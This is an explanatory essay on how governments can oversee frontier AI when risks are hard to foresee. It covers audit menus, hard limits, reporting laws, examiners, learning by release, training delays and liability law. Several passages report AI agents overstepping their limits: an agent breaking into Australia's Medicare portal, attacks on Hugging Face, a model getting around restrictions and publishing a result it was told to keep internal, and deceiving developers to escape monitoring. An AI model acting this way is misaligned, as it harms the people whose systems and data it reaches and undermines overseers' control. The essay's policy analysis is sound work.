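Some invented figures show how the menu should work. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a safe company has a 1 per cent chance of causing one while a risky company has a 10 per cent chance. Under strict liability, they can expect to pay $10 million and $100 million respectively. Either company can replace that liability with a $5 million audit, but it pays a $200 million fine if the auditor finds it to be risky. The auditor catches 80 per cent of risky companies and never accuses a safe one. The safe company chooses the audit, because $5 million is less than $10 million. The risky company chooses liability, because it could expect to pay $165 million with the audit, which is more than $100 million. The regulator can therefore tell from each company's choice whether it is safe or risky.

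Suppose instead that neither company knows whether it is risky, and each thinks the chances are even. Each would expect to pay $85 million with the audit and $55 million under liability, so both would choose liability and the regulator would learn nothing about whether either is risky. If both put the chance of being risky at 5 per cent, they would choose the audit, with an expected cost of $13 million against $14.5 million under liability. A company's choice therefore reveals how confident it is, but not whether it is right. The blog post also raises this problem, using the example of start-ups that are still learning about their own systems.

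In the confident case, the auditor would probably still catch the risky company, but the knowledge would come from the auditor's tests, and the menu would add nothing. If the auditor didn't know what to look for either, the company would pass the audit.

### Setting a limit without trusting reports

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, analyse a situation closer to frontier AI. A company and a regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that a technology is safe. The company may then learn more in private as it develops the technology, and the development is irreversible. The regulator does not know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Given the same evidence, the company wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people would suffer some of the harm.

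Koh and Sanguanmoo, both economists at MIT, look for the rule that gives the public the best guarantee, meaning the best result under whichever pattern of learning turns out worst. Their answer is a fixed fee and a hard limit. Once the company has paid the fee, it can develop the technology up to the limit at no further charge, and it may not go beyond. If l is the level of development, μ₀ is the shared starting estimate, and U and V are the expected payoffs of the company and the public, the limit L* is the level that maximises:

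[U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0)] + V(μ₀, l)

The fee is U(μ₀, L*) − U(μ₀, 0), which is all the company could expect to gain by going to the limit without learning anything new. The company is still willing to take part because anything it learns along the way can only improve its decisions.

An example shows why the limit has to be hard. Suppose another step of development would gain 10 units if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, society would lose 100 units, 10 of them borne by the company. The company will go ahead whenever it thinks the technology is more than 50 per cent likely to be safe, but the public would want it to go ahead only above about 91 per cent. Below 50 per cent, the company stops by itself, and the public would agree. A charge on every step could upset this agreement by making the company stop when the public would prefer it to continue. But between 50 and 91 per cent, which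 Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, only the limit will stop the company.

If a regulator raised the limit for companies that report good news, a weakly optimistic company would report good news too. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that no menu of options can improve on their guarantee. The problem is worst for rare, extreme harms, because every year without a disaster makes the company more confident. A regulator that learns for itself can do better by adjusting the limit as its estimate changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo take this as a reason to value expertise in regulators.

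The mathematics depends on some strong assumptions. One is an agreed starting probability that the technology is harmful, but under Knightian uncertainty nobody has a sound basis for one. Another is that the regulator plans for the worst case, though a regulator with a fair idea of how companies learn could plan for something better. The analysis also assumes that the company can only give assurances, whereas an AI company can give officials the model to test. Test results change what the officials themselves believe, so they could justify moving the limit when a company's assurance could not.

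### Reporting and audit laws

The main American and European rules mostly ask for the kinds of knowledge that are easy to send.

| Channel | What the developer provides | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, reports of critical incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | The public gets the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months |
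| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and reports of critical incidents | The public gets the framework; state officials get the reports | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Evidence for an audit | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
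| US executive order of June 2026 | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Federal evaluators | During a 30-day window before release |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York deadline. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of frontier developers. Article 55 also requires companies to test their most capable models and reduce the risks they find.

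In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and gives officials the power to check it. Singer and colleagues see this as a way out of the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long, because the evidence can inform better rules later. They don't regard the law as final, and want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

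The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The FRONTIER Act's July text went further, with four separate triggers for a report, three of which required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The text also cut the deadline to 72 hours, from 15 days in the earlier Great American AI Act draft.

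The June executive order lets developers and the government share knowledge with each other. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency would administer. A company cannot design such tests if they depend on secrets that only the government holds. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that the order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for contact with developers before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licences or permits. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that President Trump had rejected a stronger draft in May,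 hours before he was due to sign it.

The administration has since obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The promises are voluntary. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could keep its promise for a long time before officials learned anything new.

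### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

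OpenAI apparently did not know for nearly eight weeks that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. It began looking only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of old training and evaluation runs. The company had the evidence all along but had not looked in the right place. A duty to monitor agents with internet access might have shortened this delay, but a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have.

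OpenAI then waited another four weeks before telling Australia. It has said that it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Tacit knowledge did not cause the delay, since OpenAI's eventual email was only five paragraphs long.

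OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not ask it for details until 22 September.

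Existing American laws would probably not have sped this up. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and SB 53 covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt. Both laws also direct reports to officials in the developer's market, who may not know whom to contact in Canberra. A duty to warn the victim directly would have suited this case better.

### Registers of developers

A register of emergency contacts for companies and governments might have saved some of those nine days. Registration requires less knowledge than almost any other form of oversight, because a company only has to state who it is, who owns it and perhaps how much computing power it uses. New York has already opened registration for large developers. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will take more than 10^25 calculations.

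The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have created a public federal register and required developers to disclose their owners to the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace* shows why this might be useful with the example of SSI, an AI start-up that was worth $32 billion when its website contained about 320 words. Officials could at least use a register to identify which companies to question. They would learn much less from it about which models are dangerous, because a developer with a better method can get the same abilities from a smaller training run.

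### Examiners and evaluators inside companies

Bank examiners learn things that never appear in a register or a written report. They read internal records, question managers and return often enough to notice changes. They can also demand improvements in private. An examiner who spent months at an AI company might pick up some of its researchers' judgement the way a new employee does, by seeing what worries the researchers.

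In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts the comparison with banks. He points out that a bank cannot easily leave its regulator because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models. American examiners also have no authority over the many developers in other countries.

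Koonin still wants companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, red-team findings, safety evaluations and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He sees "genuine merit" in continuous contact between examiners and companies, but he objects to treating this as control over AI development worldwide. He warns that record-keeping requirements can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies fill in forms without making anyone safer.

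The risk of companies leaving seems smaller for the biggest American developers than Koonin suggests. They depend on enormous data centres, American chips and American customers, and could not move all of that quickly. His point is stronger for companies that publish their weights and for foreign companies. An examiner who sees only part of the industry can also still learn about the dangers of the models in that part.

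Regulators who have access to a company's knowledge may still not act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but did not make it fix them in time.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, quotes Maloy as wanting companies to show that "they've done their homework" before wide release. The evaluators would test models before internal use, so they could see early versions like those that caused trouble at Anthropic and OpenAI.

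Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. That is close to the hard limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis, and the evaluators would give officials the knowledge to adjust it. But the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. For a time, officials might be able to halt a model without having people in place who could tell them when to do so.

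Outside evaluators working at OpenAI would probably not have caught the Medicare breach in June, because they would have had the same billions of runs to check as the company's own security team. But once that team had written up the breach in August, an evaluator on site could have told the Australian government within days.

### Reports that nobody can interpret

Officials can receive a report promptly and still not know what it means. Suppose two companies each report that their model completed 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. One company gave its model a single attempt at each task, and the other allowed ten attempts and better tools. The first model is probably much more dangerous, but the two reports give the same figure. The Institute for Security and Technology counts comparable transparency reports among the parts of OpenAI's blueprint that still lack methods. In its view,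 the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in order, because some make sense only after others have produced the means to fulfil them.

Even a clear test result may not settle whether a model is safe. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that testers can learn a great deal about a model and still not be able to say when they have tested it enough. A regulator can't solve that problem by asking for longer reports.

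The number of reports is also a problem. Suppose an office receives 1,000 incident reports a year, ten of them serious. If its staff flag nine of those ten but also wrongly flag a tenth of the rest, they will have 108 reports to investigate, and only one in 12 will be serious. A narrower definition of an incident would reduce the number of reports, but it might exclude a case like the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

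Governments that lack expertise may also overreact. The Institute for Law & AI criticises how the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable after learning of a vulnerability. It says the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise, using powers that Congress had not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. It takes no position on whether the controls were wise.

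A government can get some of the missing judgement by hiring people who have it. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* at Oxford, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports required under SB 53. But developers hire such people too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the paper's writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI.

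Officials depend less on a company's account when they can rerun its tests. To do that, they need the model, the test and a record of the tools and attempts the company allowed, and a company can hand over all of these. Koonin also wants public money for research into how neural networks work, because companies have too little reason to pay for findings that everyone can use. He thinks progress there would make future models easier to oversee, but Ball doubts that anyone will ever explain a whole network, which suggests that officials should not wait for such progress.

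## Whether trial and error corrects mistakes in time

Officials who rerun a developer's tests can learn only about the dangers those tests cover. Other dangers emerge when people start using a model, so some developers and many opponents of regulation would rather release models, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. Hayek thought markets corrected errors in much this way, through losses that push firms to change what they do. Whether this approach works for AI depends on how quickly people discover a mistake and how much damage it has done by then.

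### The case for learning by release

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. Its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with existing systems would be of little use, and the safest course would be to treat each one more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects continuous progress, with each system somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, the best way to make the next model safe is to learn how people use and misuse the current one, and each release also gives society time to adapt.

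Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the post because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post does allow for exceptions. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release the model's inventions but not the model itself.

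The argument relies heavily on each model being similar to the last, because otherwise the lessons from one aren't useful for the next. Watching how people used Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would have revealed little about how well Mythos Preview could write exploits. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, prefer learning from use for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations must change how they work before they can make full use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes. They therefore recommend resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, an email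 provider can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

Resilience is attractive when nobody can foresee much, because a hospital with good backups can recover from many kinds of attack. But somebody has to pay for the backups before an attack. Slow change is also more plausible for hospitals and law firms than for criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new hacking tool.

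### What correction requires

Trial and error corrects a mistake only if somebody notices the harm and the news reaches a person who can still undo the damage or at least stop it from growing.

OpenAI had most of this when it tested a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of its staff monitored access to the model. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not covered, including getting around restrictions that had made previous models give up. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and added software that monitors whole sessions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that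 had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence for learning from use, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The users were employees, the company had records of their sessions, and the people who discovered the problem worked for the organisation that could switch the model off. After a public release, a victim of fraud may never find out that the criminal used a chatbot, let alone which one, and so won't complain to the company that could fix it.

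Even with these advantages, OpenAI could not undo everything. It had told the model to report the result of one task only inside the company, but the model published it on GitHub as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This leak seems to have done no harm, but leaked model weights could spread in the same way, with much worse results.

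When OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, it apparently did not yet know that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal a month earlier.

### Releasing now or testing first

Even if people notice and stop a harm quickly, its first occurrence may do too much damage. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods but has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. A harmful model does its damage in the first period of use, and the developer then withdraws it. Testing the model first would take one period and catch 60 per cent of harmful models.

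If the harm is 40 units, releasing the model now is worth 17.5 units on average, with a 95 per cent chance of gaining 20 units and a 5 per cent chance of losing 30 (40 units of harm minus 10 of benefit). Testing first is worth only 8.9 units, because it gives up the benefits during testing and still leaves a 2 per cent chance of releasing a harmful model. Trial and error is the better method in this case, because the mistake does little harm compared with the benefits of an early release.

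If the harm is 400 units, releasing now has an average value of −0.5, compared with 1.7 for testing first. The developer notices the problem and withdraws the model as quickly as before, but most of the harm has already happened by then.

A firm that gets all the benefit and bears only a tenth of the 400 units of harm will still release the model, because it bears 40 units, the same as when the total harm was 40. It could make this choice even if it fully understood the risk. Liability law is one way to make it bear more of the harm.

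The result also depends on the 5 per cent figure. If p is the chance that the model is harmful, and the harm is 400 units, the two choices are worth:

Release now: 20 − 410p

Test first: 10 − 166p

Releasing now is better if p, the chance of harm, is below about 4.1 per cent, and testing first is better if p is higher. Above about 6 per cent, even testing first has a negative value, and the developer should not release the model at all. An official would have to know whether p was 3, 5 or 7 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely for a new frontier model. The same problem arises at a lower threshold if the harm is larger. At 4,000 units, releasing now is better only if p is below about 0.4 per cent.

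Better tests make it less important to know p. If testing caught 90 per cent of harmful models, it would be the best choice whenever p was between about 3 and 20 per cent. An official who couldn't say whether the chance of harm was 5 or 15 per cent would still know to choose testing. Researchers can also measure how much a test catches more easily than they can estimate p, at least for known dangers that they can plant in models.

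A developer could also start with a small release. Suppose it offers the model to a tenth of its users in the first period, which brings a tenth of the benefit and, if the model is harmful, a tenth of the 400 units of harm. If this trial reveals every harmful model, it is worth 8.5 units, far more than either of the other choices. If it reveals only 60 per cent of them, it is worth 0.7 units, less than the laboratory test, which catches the same share without hurting anyone. The trial has to reveal about 65 per cent to be the better choice.

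### Learning by waiting

Economists have studied choices like this since at least 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about whether to develop natural areas. People who dam a valley cannot get it back. If they expect to know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has value because they can use that information before deciding whether to build. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for people who are not averse to risk.

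ICLE uses the same principle to argue for the opposite, strategic forbearance. It wants governments to wait because it regards regulations as hard to reverse, whereas Arrow and Fisher were concerned about irreversible development. The principle favours whichever step is easier to reverse, so it supports a rule that expires after a year over a permanent one, and offering a model through an app over publishing its weights.

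Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. They imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and industries that have already adopted it may be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that the models harm students.

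In their model, it is best for an industry to adopt the technology once the immediate gain is greater than:

(the current risk of disaster) × (the chance of being unable to switch back) × (the lasting loss from being stuck)

The risk of disaster falls as time passes without one, so adoption should be gradual. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology leads to a disaster, which would take five years to arrive on average. The current risk is about 4 per cent a year. Suppose also that an industry would gain 10 units a year from the technology but, if a disaster happened, would have an even chance of being unable to switch back and losing 1,000 units. It should wait, because its expected loss is 20 units a year, which is more than it would gain. After about four years without a disaster, the expected loss falls to 10 units a year and the industry can adopt. An industry that would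 lose 4,000 units should wait about 11 years. These figures ignore the technology's improvement over time.

Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly if a disaster would do great damage. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total.

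Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each industry could fully correct this. If the government cannot set separate taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough.

### Learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different answer from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing one assumption. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms show up only in use, so people are more likely to discover them when AI is more widely used. His examples, according to Economic Policy's *Learning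 about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all hard to study in a laboratory.

Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better if people can stop using AI once they discover a harm. Waiting would teach them nothing, while a year of wide use would bring either benefits or a clear warning. Even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first year may want to adopt it to find out whether it does. If people cannot reverse adoption, Gans agrees that caution has value, although some early use may still be worthwhile for what they learn from it.

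A two-year version of Gans's model, with invented figures, shows how much these assumptions matter. Full adoption brings 10 units of benefit a year and, if AI is harmful, does 100 units of damage a year. Second-year benefits and damage count for 90 per cent as much as those in the first year. If learning comes from use, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If learning comes with time, people know after a year whether AI is harmful, even if no one has adopted it. The table gives the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first year.

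| How people learn | Can they stop using AI? | If the chance of harm is 8 per cent | If it is 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From use | Yes | All | All |
| From use | No | About 65 per cent | None |
| With time | Yes | All | None |
| With time | No | None | None |

At 8 per cent, the best policy ranges from full adoption to none, even though every row has the same benefits, damage and chance of harm. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether to wait if they have different ideas about how anyone will find out whether it is harmful.

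Neither assumption about learning fits every danger. A laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws in software, and Acemoglu and Lensman reasonably point out that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Agents' misbehaviour during long sessions is closer to Gans's assumption, since it often appeared only when employees gave the models real work. Only some releases can be reversed, too. A company can withdraw an app but not published weights, and withdrawing the app doesn't make medical records private again once they are public.

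Both models treat AI as a single technology that is either harmful or safe. But developers keep replacing frontier systems with new ones, so a year without harm from one system is weaker evidence about its successor than the equations imply. Both models also start from a known probability of harm, so neither solves the problem of having no basis for estimating it.

In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than a pause. This is sensible, but his own model shows why it is difficult. If the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people using AI, an experiment with 5 per cent of people would miss the harm 95 times out of 100. Small experiments are useful only if somebody monitors them much more closely than ordinary use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

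### Anthropic's training delay

Developers can also slow down before a model exists. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

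OpenAI's two-week pause in August was closer to ordinary trial and error, because it followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company used the time partly to improve its monitoring, aiming for an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI estimated this would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Liu adds that some internet users wondered whether other companies would start citing safety when their training runs were going badly, since outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

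The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them when the run starts.

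Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this practice continued as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one.

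These results come from a model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland stresses that some of them are uncertain. They also don't measure whether Anthropic will use its six weeks well. If the company closes a gap through which somebody could have stolen its weights, that would be well worth two or three days of lost progress. But the delay gives governments, schools and software maintainers little extra time to prepare. Amodei has written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but even a 60-day waiting period would gain only about a third of a year.

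### The costs of waiting

A longer delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he hopes, a year's delay could lead to many deaths. He nevertheless calls building the technology too fast "reckless" and wants to slow it down without stopping. On this view, a wait of a few weeks is much easier to justify than one of several years, unless the longer wait prevents a catastrophe.

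Competition makes it harder for a company to wait. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. A company that waits may lose customers and researchers, and the public may be no safer if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Suppose the harm in the release-or-test example is 400 units, and a less careful competitor has a model with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If that model took over the market for both periods, the average result would be a loss of 21 units. Testing first would then be worse than releasing now if it led to more than about a 10 per cent chance of the competitor taking over the market.

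This calculation assumes that an early release by the careful company would keep the careless one out of the market. If the careless company would release its model anyway, the careful company's early release only adds a second dangerous model. So "somebody else will build it" justifies releasing early only if doing so would change what the other company does. A company that waits can also learn from its rivals' mistakes, though it may lose sales in the meantime.

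The same question arises between the United States and China. In the passage about the training delay, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions, partly because it has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

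A six-week delay fits within either of the leads Amodei describes, so Anthropic could decide on it alone. A delay of several years would require an agreement, and each side would want to check that the others were keeping it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe the technical and governance tools for such pacing do not exist yet, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

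## Whether courts and insurers can deal with unforeseen harm

Courts can already make a company pay for harm it has done, whereas an agreement to slow down could take years to negotiate. Defenders of restraint depend on the courts because they want governments to wait until there is harm to correct. The Trump administration takes a similar view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But there are few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the business using an agent should pay for harm the agent causes (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

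A judge hears a case after something has gone wrong, so needs less foresight than a legislator. The developer's foresight still matters, because most claims for accidental harm allege negligence.

### Negligence and strict liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. Courts compare its conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, and a reasonable company guards only against dangers it could foresee. The company is also liable only for the kind of harm that made its conduct careless. In a standard textbook example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks somebody's toe. The man was careless because the child might shoot someone, and a broken toe from a dropped gun is a different kind of harm, so he does not have to pay for it.

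Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to products with manufacturing faults, such as a bottle that explodes. Foreseeability still matters under this rule, though less. Courts apply it to blasting because blasting is well known to be capable of hurting people however careful the blaster is. Courts would have to decide whether running a frontier model belongs in the same category.

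### Dickinson's case for existing law

Dickinson thinks existing tort law can deal with AI, and one of his examples is defamation. ChatGPT generated a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the statement, but publishers have long been liable for errors caused by badly designed machines, and for false statements they leave up after learning about them. Liability for leaving a statement up requires no foresight from the developer, because the victim can report the mistake. This rule works less well for a cyberattack, which may be over before anyone complains.

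Dickinson admits that some accidents are harder. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another car. The cause might be the code, the training data or an interaction between several systems, and nobody may be able to tell which. He offers courts several options:

- They can leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance.
- They can presume carelessness if such accidents ordinarily happen only when somebody has been careless. In the leading case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a man in the street. An American court used similar reasoning in 2013 to let lawsuits over suddenly accelerating Toyotas proceed, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug.
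- They can compare the AI's record with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause when doing the same task, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes.
- They can impose strict liability.

The middle two options suit cars because courts can draw on a long record of ordinary accidents. Courts have no such record for hundreds of AI agents working together on a task that no person has ever done. Dickinson shows that courts have the tools to decide these cases, but because he does not argue for any one option, he does not show how they will rule. Choosing between leaving the loss with the victim and imposing strict liability is also a large policy decision, and companies may have to wait years for courts to make it.

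Current law also has gaps. The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

### Whether unpredictability is itself foreseeable

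Whether a court finds that a developer could have foreseen a harm depends on how broadly the court describes it. Suppose a business asks an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier of bandages, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers to see what the hospital pays. The developer can truthfully say that nobody predicted this, and will probably win if the court asks whether anyone could have foreseen an attack on that hospital for that reason. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported agents getting around restrictions to finish a task, so the developer will probably lose if the court asks whether anyone could have foreseen that kind of behaviour.

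Courts can hold people liable for an injury even if they couldn't have foreseen every detail of it. In an 1891 Wisconsin case that Dickinson cites, a schoolboy who kicked a classmate's shin had to pay for the whole injury, though it was much worse than anyone would have expected. The kick was deliberate, but courts apply much the same rule in negligence cases.

A panel of British lawyers chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos applied this reasoning to AI in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thought an English court would very probably hold an AI system's developer or the business using it liable for what the system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The panel's statement is not binding, but courts are likely to pay attention to it.

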